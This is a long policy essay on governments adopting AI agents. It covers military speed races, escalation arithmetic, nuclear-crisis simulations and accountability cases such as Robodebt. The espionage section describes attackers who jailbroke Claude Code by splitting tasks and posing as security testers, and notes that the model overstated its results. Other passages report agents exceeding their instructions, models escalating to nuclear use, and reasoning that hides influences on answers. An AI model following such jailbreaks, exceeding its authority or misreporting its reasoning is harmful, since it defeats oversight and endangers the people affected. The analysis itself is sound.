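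## Does faster adoption bring strategic advantage or greater danger?

The cap and the hold that limit what a hijacked refund agent can do also slow the agent down. A benefits office can tolerate the delay, but a government with an armed rival may fear that the rival will accept fewer limits and act faster.

Supporters of faster adoption claim that a state gains a lasting advantage if it lets software act before its rivals let theirs. An advantage that rivals copy within a year is a poor reason to accept serious risks. Opponents claim that when rivals use fast systems against each other, accidents become more likely and conflicts are more likely to escalate into more violence than either side wanted.

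Faster adoption can bring both strategic advantage and greater danger. In a simple model with two equal rivals, a state that automates alone gains 10 points of advantage and its rival loses 10. Each state that automates also adds a risk of accidental war, which lowers both states' results by 4 points. The table shows one state's result.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State stays slow | 0 | −14 |
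| State automates | 6 | −8 |

Each state does better by automating, whatever the other does, but if both automate, each ends up at −8 instead of the 0 it would get if neither did. If the shared risk from each state's automation were 12 points instead of 4, a state would do worse by automating even if its rival already had, falling from −22 to −24. Matching a rival's speed is therefore justified only if the advantage is larger than the added danger, and nobody knows the real value of either.

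### What US policy orders

The US government has largely accepted the case for speed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War), issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he doesn't estimate either risk. Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people want.

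The strategy turns this view into deadlines and powers:

- AI suppliers must be able to get their newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- Officials who refuse the chief AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days.
- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

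Hegseth wants officials to remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. But testing is hard to fit within a 30-day deadline. By the statistical rule used earlier, specialists need about 3,000 error-free decisions to show that an error rate is below 0.1 per cent. If they checked 100 a day, that one measurement would take the full 30 days, and a newer model might be out before they finished.

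President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 also calls for faster adoption. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition without needing approval before it acts, if someone could correct it afterwards.

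Hegseth's strategy called for the first projects to give demonstrations to their users by early July, while Trump gave officials until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The department therefore planned to demonstrate its systems before it had a standard way to test them.

### Paperwork, planning and commands

Much of this programme has little to do with weapons. The strategy launched seven projects, and in September Hegseth announced a separate military command for autonomous warfare. The table covers the parts most relevant to whether software would act.

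| Programme | Its work | Would software move forces by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Gives up to three million staff access to commercial AI models | No |
| Enterprise Agents | Develops agents for office workflows | No, though they may change records |
| Agent Network | Scans intelligence and gives commanders options | No, according to the department |
| Swarm Forge | Tests new ways of fighting with AI | Possibly |
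| Autonomous Warfare Command | Will build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons | Depends on the weapon, since many drones have remote pilots |

A military agent that files travel claims raises the same questions as a civilian one. Its mistakes waste money and time, and other states would hardly notice them. Logistics is less clear-cut, because an agent could weaken a unit by sending fuel to the wrong port, or move large stocks towards a border in a way that could look like preparation for an attack.

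Agent Network is closer to combat. The January strategy promised agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps between finding a target and striking it. The Department of War's later announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, is narrower, stating that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves every decision to commanders.

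On that description, Agent Network is an advisory system, but it presents options within seconds and is meant to shorten the time before someone acts. An officer who received one option a minute would judge 480 in an eight-hour shift, the kind of workload that made reviewers careless in the experiments on approval. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If officers accepted nearly all of Agent Network's options, that definition would describe its role better than "advice" does.

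The new Autonomous Warfare Command shows how quickly the Pentagon is reorganising around such weapons. A memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. A command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The command's stated mission is as much about cost as autonomy. It is meant to produce cheap drones that can defeat expensive weapons, and a person could control many of those drones.

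### What China promotes and restricts

China's cabinet, the State Council, set broad targets for adopting AI agents in its "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025. Smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. As with the UAE's target, the plan does not specify what the percentages refer to, so a phone with a built-in assistant could count as much as an agent that issues permits.

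Adoption outside government grew rapidly in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) traces its spread from developers and small businesses to cloud companies and local governments. The agent runs on the user's computer, where it can read and change files, operate a browser and keep working while the user is offline.

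In March, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-run companies, including banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers because of the security risks those abilities posed. China was promoting agents across its economy while keeping a popular one away from official files, so competition with the United States evidently didn't force it to accept every available agent.

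Chinese military writers have long expected AI to speed up war. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the analyst Elsa Kania, describes Chinese military thinkers who predicted that people would eventually be unable to keep up with machines in combat and would have to leave more decisions to them.

Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Many of the writers thought that poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing would hold back military AI, and some worried about escalation. Journal articles are weak evidence of what an army will do, but these cast some doubt on the claim in Trump's memorandum that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate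 human oversight".

Each side can also cite the other as its reason to hurry. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on autonomous weapons reports that some US defence leaders think the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. If Chinese planners reason the same way, both countries could build weapons that neither would want if the other did not have them.

### Does the first adopter keep its lead?

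The best historical evidence against a race to be first comes from *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding compares three industrial revolutions and argues that the country that pulled ahead economically in each was the one that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. The usual explanation is that the leading country dominated the newest industries. In Ding's account, spreading the technology took decades and depended on training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

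In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised production across far more industries and became the leading economy. A century later, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chip but didn't overtake the United States, where businesses made wider use of computers.

A government that starts late can overtake an earlier one if better records and more trained staff let it convert work faster. Suppose one government converts 5 per cent of its suitable work to agents each year, and a second starts two years later but converts 15 per cent a year. Three years after the first government started, both have converted 15 per cent, and the second then moves ahead.

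Ding's cases concern economic growth over several decades, so they are weak evidence about a six-week war. AI may also spread faster than machine tools did, since an office can install a new model in a day. But a rival can install it just as quickly. Once a company releases a model publicly, a state that adopts it within 30 days has only a short lead over one that takes a few months, unless export controls deny the rival access. A lasting lead would have to come from something harder to copy. The Department of War's own list of advantages includes computing power and operational data from two decades of fighting.

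Ding's argument supports adopting AI widely, including for the routine administrative work that employs most people in a defence ministry. It gives less support to waiving tests to bring one weapon into service a few months earlier.

### What Ukraine shows

The war in Ukraine provides the clearest evidence that software that acts can help on a battlefield. Small attack drones usually need a radio link to their pilots, and both armies jam those links. Some drones now carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres if the link fails.

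Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 667 drones for 100 hits without the software and 133 with it. Even if the software doubled the price of each drone, the army would save more than half the money.

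This is a large advantage from very limited authority. The pilot still chooses the target, and the software controls the drone for only a few seconds. The result therefore does little to support letting software choose targets or direct a whole operation. The comparison is also uncontrolled, since units may give their better drones to their better pilots.

The advantage may also be brief. Both armies quickly copy and counter each other's methods, and both also use drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which are immune to radio jamming without needing autonomy. Ukraine still had urgent reasons to adopt the software, because an advantage that lasts three months can save a town. A country at peace has more time to test and gains less from adopting a method early, because its enemy may learn to counter it before any war begins.

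### A spying campaign run mostly by agents

States have already let AI agents act in cyber operations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

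The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a security firm test its defences. Claude then searched for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People made decisions at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking in.

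If an agent does 85 per cent of the work, the same team could in principle run nearly seven times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller, because the attackers had to check Claude's results. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. The 2026 security tests show that Claude has improved since then, so a newer model might need less checking.

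The campaign is good evidence that agents make spying cheaper, but not that they give anyone a lasting lead. The attackers relied on a product that many other people could rent, and their supplier noticed them and closed their accounts. A state with its own capable model would avoid that problem, and more than one state has such models. Defenders can also use agents.

Cheaper spying also increases the danger. A state that finds an intruder in its power grid often can't tell whether the intruder is collecting information or preparing to cut off the electricity. If agents allow spies to enter seven times as many networks, states will have more occasions to misjudge an intruder's purpose. An agent that exceeds its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, could also cause damage during an operation meant only to collect information.

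### Thirty moves in half an hour

Ministers meeting in a crisis may need 30 minutes to understand what has happened and agree on a response. If each automated reply takes one minute, the two sides will make 30 moves in that time, 15 each. The next table is based on the assumptions that one reply in 100 results from a serious misreading of the other side and that these misreadings are independent.

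| Time per reply | Moves in 30 minutes | Chance of at least one misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 6 | 6% |
| 1 minute | 30 | 26% |
| 1 second | 1,800 | Almost 100% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, but at the slowest speed officials can find a misreading before the other side responds to it. At one reply a minute, a mistake in the third move may have shaped the next 27 moves before anyone checks it.

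A crisis can also grow when agents make no mistakes and follow rules that their owners may have thought cautious. Suppose two states let agents defend their networks, and each agent responds to an attack by disabling 10 per cent more servers on the other side than it has just lost. If the first move disables 10 servers, the fifth disables about 15 and the thirtieth about 159.

A state could limit its own agent to five replies before it needs new permission. The ministers would then face a much smaller incident, though the state might be exposed if its rival's agent kept going. To reduce that exposure, the state could let its agent keep blocking hostile traffic on its own network but require permission for anything that affects the rival's network. Designers also choose how fast an agent acts. An agent doesn't get frightened or tired, and a state can instruct it to wait an hour before it retaliates.

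Accidents at this speed have already killed people. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, which left little chance to question the classification. They accepted it and shot the plane down, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The Patriots also shot down Iraqi missiles, and a slower system might have let some through.

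### Simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have put language models in command of imaginary states to see whether the models would escalate conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. He wanted to observe how models choose in a nuclear crisis, whereas earlier work had mostly relied on theory or surveys of people's views.

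On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted what the opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could promise restraint and then attack. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. Large nuclear attacks on the opponent's country were rare. No model surrendered or fully conceded, although some reduced their level of violence. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

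The deadline result is the most relevant to the argument about speed, because it suggests that time pressure can change a model's choices as well as leave less time to check them. A designer who tested a model only in slow, open-ended exercises could miss this effect.

The simulation can't show how likely a real system would be to recommend using nuclear weapons. Twenty-one games among three models are too few to estimate how often anything would happen. The models are also now old, had only the information in the game's text, and may have responded as if it were fiction, in which crises tend to end dramatically. Still, Payne's results show that these models could choose nuclear use in a game, which is a good reason not to assume that a model shares people's reluctance.

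The games also lacked human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with simulated teams of language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and they behaved differently depending on their instructions. The broad agreement would not be very reassuring if the differences included the most dangerous choices.

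Another weakness of simulations is that early moves affect everything that follows. A later experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), addressed this by giving nine models the same history of nine escalating rounds and having them choose only the tenth move. Only one side had nuclear weapons. The experimenters changed nothing except the language of the text, so any difference in the final move came from the language.

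The models' responses also depended on how the experimenters worded the question. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse in a command centre, where the request might look like routine planning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

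Reduced human control may be one source of both the advantage and the danger. Payne cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control over them. An opponent may believe a threat that nobody can call off, but people would also be unable to stop the system if it misread a radar signal.

### The present rules on weapons

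US policy permits autonomous weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each strike. When the directive came out, Michael Horowitz, then a Defense Department policy official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it didn't prohibit any particular weapon system.

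The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the forces receive them. It exempts some, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a US agent that broke into foreign networks as Claude did.

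Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The latest published text still dates from January 2023. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that this version lacks specific testing protocols for AI, even though the military has used AI-powered systems in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. An update could add such protocols, or it could shorten the reviews to match the January strategy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) shows that Congress is working on its own rules, though a committee's approval doesn't make them law.

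International talks on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly than the weapons themselves. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that by early September, US and Russian opposition had made diplomats doubt that a conference planned for November would succeed.

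The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument" and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing law of war is enough. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

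The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC, which objects to letting machines decide whom to kill, regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the result a "watered-down agreement". Even if the experts finish on schedule, the new US command should by then have been operating for more than a year.

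The 98 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the United States and Russia, as other states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Such a treaty wouldn't bind the countries most likely to use these weapons, but it could make them harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

### Nuclear decisions

Governments have agreed more easily on nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. It was the first time the leaders of the two countries had said so together.

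Their statement is a political promise with no definitions or inspections, and it covers only the decision itself. Software could still detect an attack, judge how serious it was and recommend a response. In 1980 people had time to discover that the warning of 2,000 Soviet missiles was false. If a president had ten minutes to decide and software reported an attack with 99 per cent confidence, the president would formally be in control but might see no real choice.

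US rules on AI in nuclear decisions have become less clear. In 2024, the Biden administration prohibited national security agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. Trump's memorandum rescinds Biden's memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance", and its public text contains no similar prohibition, though the classified annex it orders might. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

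Under the earlier model, nuclear launch is the case where the shared danger is most likely to exceed any advantage. A state gains little from launching a few minutes sooner if its submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate. Each side therefore has reason to keep people in control even if it can't check whether the other does. A state that fears losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack has a stronger motive to automate, so protecting weapons against such an attack may do more to keep people in control than another joint statement.

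### Can anyone verify limits on software?

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as missile silos and bombers. A drone that waits for a pilot's permission may look exactly like one that doesn't. Because its owner can change it from one to the other with a software update, inspecting its code would reveal little about what it was running even a day later.

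Inspecting the code thoroughly enough to be useful would also reveal how to defeat the weapon. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth discuss these problems in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) and suggest more intrusive inspections or restrictions on a weapon's physical features. A treaty could, for example, limit how far an uncrewed aircraft can fly or what it can carry, and inspectors could measure both without seeing any code.

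Another proposal, from Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), would let inspectors check how a state used its weapons in a past attack. The state would keep sealed records of each attack, including the operator's command and what the operator could see. It would also lodge a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask for the record and compare it with the fingerprint.

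The fingerprint would prevent a state from rewriting a record later, but the state could enter a false one at the start or leave an attack out. Even a genuine record might show only that an operator pressed a button every four seconds all night. The fingerprint would still help a government that wanted to prove it had kept its word, which may be useful after an accident.

Rules about behaviour are easier to check than rules about software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships and aircraft should act when they met at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks. Each side could see whether the other complied. Rivals could agree that no uncrewed aircraft will come within 50 kilometres of a nuclear missile base. Radar could detect a violation whether a person or a program was flying the aircraft. The two states would also need a direct line to ask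 for an explanation before any automated system responded.

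## Who answers when a government's software does harm?

One government can use a direct line to demand an explanation from another, but if a program wrongly stops someone's pension, that person may not know whether to ask an official, an agency or the software's supplier. Asking who is accountable raises four questions that can have different answers.

| Question | If an agent wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit |
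|---|---|
| Who had legal authority to act? | The body or official that the law names |
| Who must explain? | Usually the office that made the decision |
| Who must repair the harm? | Usually the state, with taxpayers' money |
| Who can face punishment? | A person who broke a law or a code of conduct |

A state can compensate victims and punish those responsible, but it can also do either without the other. Older, rule-based systems provide the best record of what happens in practice, because the legal cases about them have had time to finish.

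### Robodebt: how averaging produced false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used fixed rules to look for people who had been overpaid social security benefits. The law set benefits by what a person actually earned each fortnight. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the system instead averaged income from tax records over a period. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported at the time. Anyone who couldn't explain the difference received a debt.

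Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. A student with no income receives it for 13 fortnights. She then stops claiming, starts a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year. She owes nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 in each. On that income she would have qualified for only A$100 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,200 in total.

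Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who had received payments while studying. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how Centrelink, the benefits agency, sent eight letters to an address she had left. When she didn't reply, it raised a debt of A$2,754 for three months in 2012, applied a 10 per cent penalty and took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned of the debt only when the refund was taken. After she sued, Centrelink used its existing powers to ask her former employer and her bank what she had earned. It found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

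The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined how this had happened. It found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). But people had designed the scheme and kept it running. The inquiry's report, which Beach quotes at length, traces the main steps:

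- In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- In February 2015, officials passed on to ministers the department's advice that the plan would need new legislation.
- By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would not change.
- By early 2017, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent, but it continued for almost three more years.

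The inquiry found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the legal warning had disappeared. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

Appeals did little to stop the scheme. A tribunal rejected averaging many times, but each ruling dealt with one person's debt, and the tribunal did not routinely publish rulings at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to learn that theirs was invalid too. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that Amato's debt was unlawful, a few days after it stopped relying on averaging alone.

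### Who paid for Robodebt

The money went through several stages.

| Stage | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the government unlawfully asserted | At least A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money it recovered from them | About A$751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, 2021 | A$112 million | About 394,000 |
| Second settlement, 2026 | Up to A$548.5 million | About 125,000 registered |

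*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives different counts, 526,000 people and 794,000 debts. By the court's figures, the government took an average of just under A$2,000 from each person who paid.

The government had refunded most of the money by the time of the first settlement, which mainly compensated people for having been without it. In the summary of its ruling on the settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". But the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He also thought the negligence claims were weak, partly because he doubted that the government owed these people a duty of care.

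The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants could now allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knows that an act is unlawful or is recklessly indifferent to whether it is. The official must also have known that the act was likely to cause harm or recklessly disregarded that risk. The government settled before these allegations went to trial, and Beach approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026.

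The Robodebt settlement provides A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. Most people who had money taken can choose a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which can include up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People who became ill after a close relative's death can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death. A company that financed the appeal is to receive A$35 million of the compensation. If all 125,000 registered claimants qualified and shared the remaining A$440 million, they would get an average of about A$3,500 each. The administrators expect to finish the individual claims in July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

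SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include about A$1.75 billion in debts that the government repaid or cancelled, which hardly count as a cost because it had no right to collect them. The two settlements total about A$660 million, excluding the government's own legal and administrative costs.

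### Who was punished

Few people were punished for a scheme of this size. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, according to its *Executive summary*. It sanctioned only four, with penalties ranging from reprimands to demotions, because it could not sanction those who had resigned or retired. The Royal Commission had recommended allowing formal disciplinary declarations against former officials and agency heads.

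The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed course after its inspector criticised how it had reached that decision. In March 2026, it reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). One had misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had misled the ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, and ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges, as Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports.

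Both corruption findings concern officials who deceived other officials. No one was found corrupt simply for sending people false debts. An official who honestly believed that averaging was lawful could have caused the same harm without acting corruptly.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could find people guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. It compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt later did. If something didn't match, the system sent questions to the person's online account, which many people no longer checked, and it could treat a failure to reply as fraud.

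The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest. The agency collected by seizing tax refunds and taking money from wages. It stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

The agency first reviewed 22,427 automatic findings and reversed about 93 per cent. A fuller review, finished in 2017, reversed 85 per cent of about 40,000 automatic findings and 44 per cent of about 22,600 findings that involved staff. The second rate may be lower because staff prevented some mistakes, or because they handled stronger cases, but many of the findings they were involved in were still wrong.

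The victims then had to establish that they could sue the state. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek money from the state for violating their rights under the Michigan constitution. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings had stopped.

### What AI agents change

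An AI agent doesn't change the legal limits on the office that uses it. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if a language model had done it, and the government would still have had to give the money back.

However, an agent's mistakes are harder to trace and prove. Robodebt applied one faulty rule to everyone, so the government's concession in Amato's case exposed a defect in hundreds of thousands of others. The government could search its records for every debt based on averaging. An agent may misread a tenancy agreement in one case, overlook a letter in another and confuse two people in a third. The other claimants would learn very little about their own cases from a successful appeal about the letter.

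Suppose an agent decides 500,000 claims and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, so that 10,000 people lose an average of A$300 each. Few would hire a lawyer over A$300, and a group lawsuit would be harder if their cases didn't share the same error. Reviewing every file for half an hour would take 250,000 hours. The office could instead re-decide a sample of claims to estimate the number of victims, but that wouldn't identify most of them.

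Responsibility also spreads across more organisations. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a model's developer, the company that hosts it and the office that uses it each control only part of the result. They warn of "moral crumple zones", in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails. The official who clicked "approve" is likely to be that person.

Canada's guide avoids some of this confusion by requiring every agent to have a named owner. But the owner can fairly answer for an agent only if she has the power to stop it, the staff to check it and access to its records. Robodebt also suggests that she should remain answerable after she leaves her job.

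### How law attributes a machine's act

A court may first have to decide whether a machine's output counts as an official decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter offering to settle his debt, including interest, for about A$839,000. An official had entered information into a computer system that produced the letter from a template. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office later said it had never agreed to cancel the interest.

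Two of the three judges on the Federal Court's appeal bench sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally needs a mental process that reaches a conclusion and some outward sign of it. Nobody had decided to cancel the interest. The third judge objected that the law should adapt to how offices now make decisions, and that people need to be able to rely on official letters.

Under the majority's reasoning, if an agent stops a benefit without any official thinking about it, a government might argue that there is no decision to appeal. Legislators can prevent this by treating a program's decision as the decision of a named office-holder. Australia's social security law does so for decisions made under arrangements that the department's secretary has approved. Such a provision establishes whose decision it is, but an unlawful calculation remains unlawful.

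Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automatic administrative decision only if a law specifically permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement that the law leaves to officials. Calculating an award from a fixed formula could meet this test, but deciding whether to forgive a late claim could not. Separate provisions cover taxes and social benefits.

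Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. The SCHUFA ruling extended this to some scores that others rely on heavily when making decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article to make clearer when organisations may use such decisions. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

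The United Kingdom has loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows significant automated decisions if people are given information about them and can respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply when a decision uses sensitive information such as health records, so decisions about disability benefits will often face a stricter test than decisions about parking permits. The Act also counts a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so an official's quick signature is unlikely to exempt it from these rules.

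Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions. Before using such a system, a federal department must complete and publish a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels.

| Level | Likely effect on people | Can software make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
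| III | High, continuing and hard to reverse | No |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | No |

Higher levels also bring stricter requirements for review and explanation. The government updated the Directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make existing systems comply.

A system that scores between 51 and 75 per cent of the maximum falls into Level III, but a department can reduce the score by 15 per cent if it has enough safeguards. A system that scored 55 per cent could therefore drop to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. If one of the safeguards was a human reviewer, the department should not be able to use the lower score to remove that reviewer. The Directive is an internal rule, so a department that breaks it doesn't automatically owe anyone compensation.

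### What evidence an appeal needs

A right to appeal is of little use to someone who can't find out what happened. The tenant whose benefit stopped after she received back pay would need at least four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The action log | That the agent read an income of £2,000 and set the award to zero |
| The version of the model, its instructions and its settings | What produced the decision, so that experts can test it again |
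| The authority used | Which law and which permission allowed the agent to stop a payment |
| The reasons | Why the office treated back pay as one month's income |

Ordinary technical logs may omit the most useful details. The Government of Canada advises departments to log the type of information an agent passes to a tool, but to record the actual values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires them. This protects privacy, but a log could then show that the agent submitted "income" without showing the amount, such as £2,000. For decisions about money or rights, the office should store the values securely and give the person affected access to them.

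Amato discovered her debt about six years after the period it covered. Suppliers often retire AI models much sooner than that, so an office could still have the log but be unable to run the model that produced it. Contracts should require suppliers to keep each model version available for as long as people can appeal.

### Do a model's reasons explain its act?

A language model can produce fluent reasons for almost any decision. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these may not be the real reasons for the decision, and that people may trust them because they sound authoritative.

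In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and when a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old and newer ones may do better, but an office would need to test its own agent before relying on the reasons it gives.

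The office can test an agent's stated reasons by changing the facts of a case. Suppose an agent refuses a claim and gives a late application as the reason. Testers could run the case 100 times unchanged and 100 times with an earlier application date. If the agent refused it 98 times in the first set and 95 in the second, lateness probably made little difference. If changing only the claimant's surname cut refusals to 60, the office would have evidence of discrimination that the stated reasons didn't reveal.

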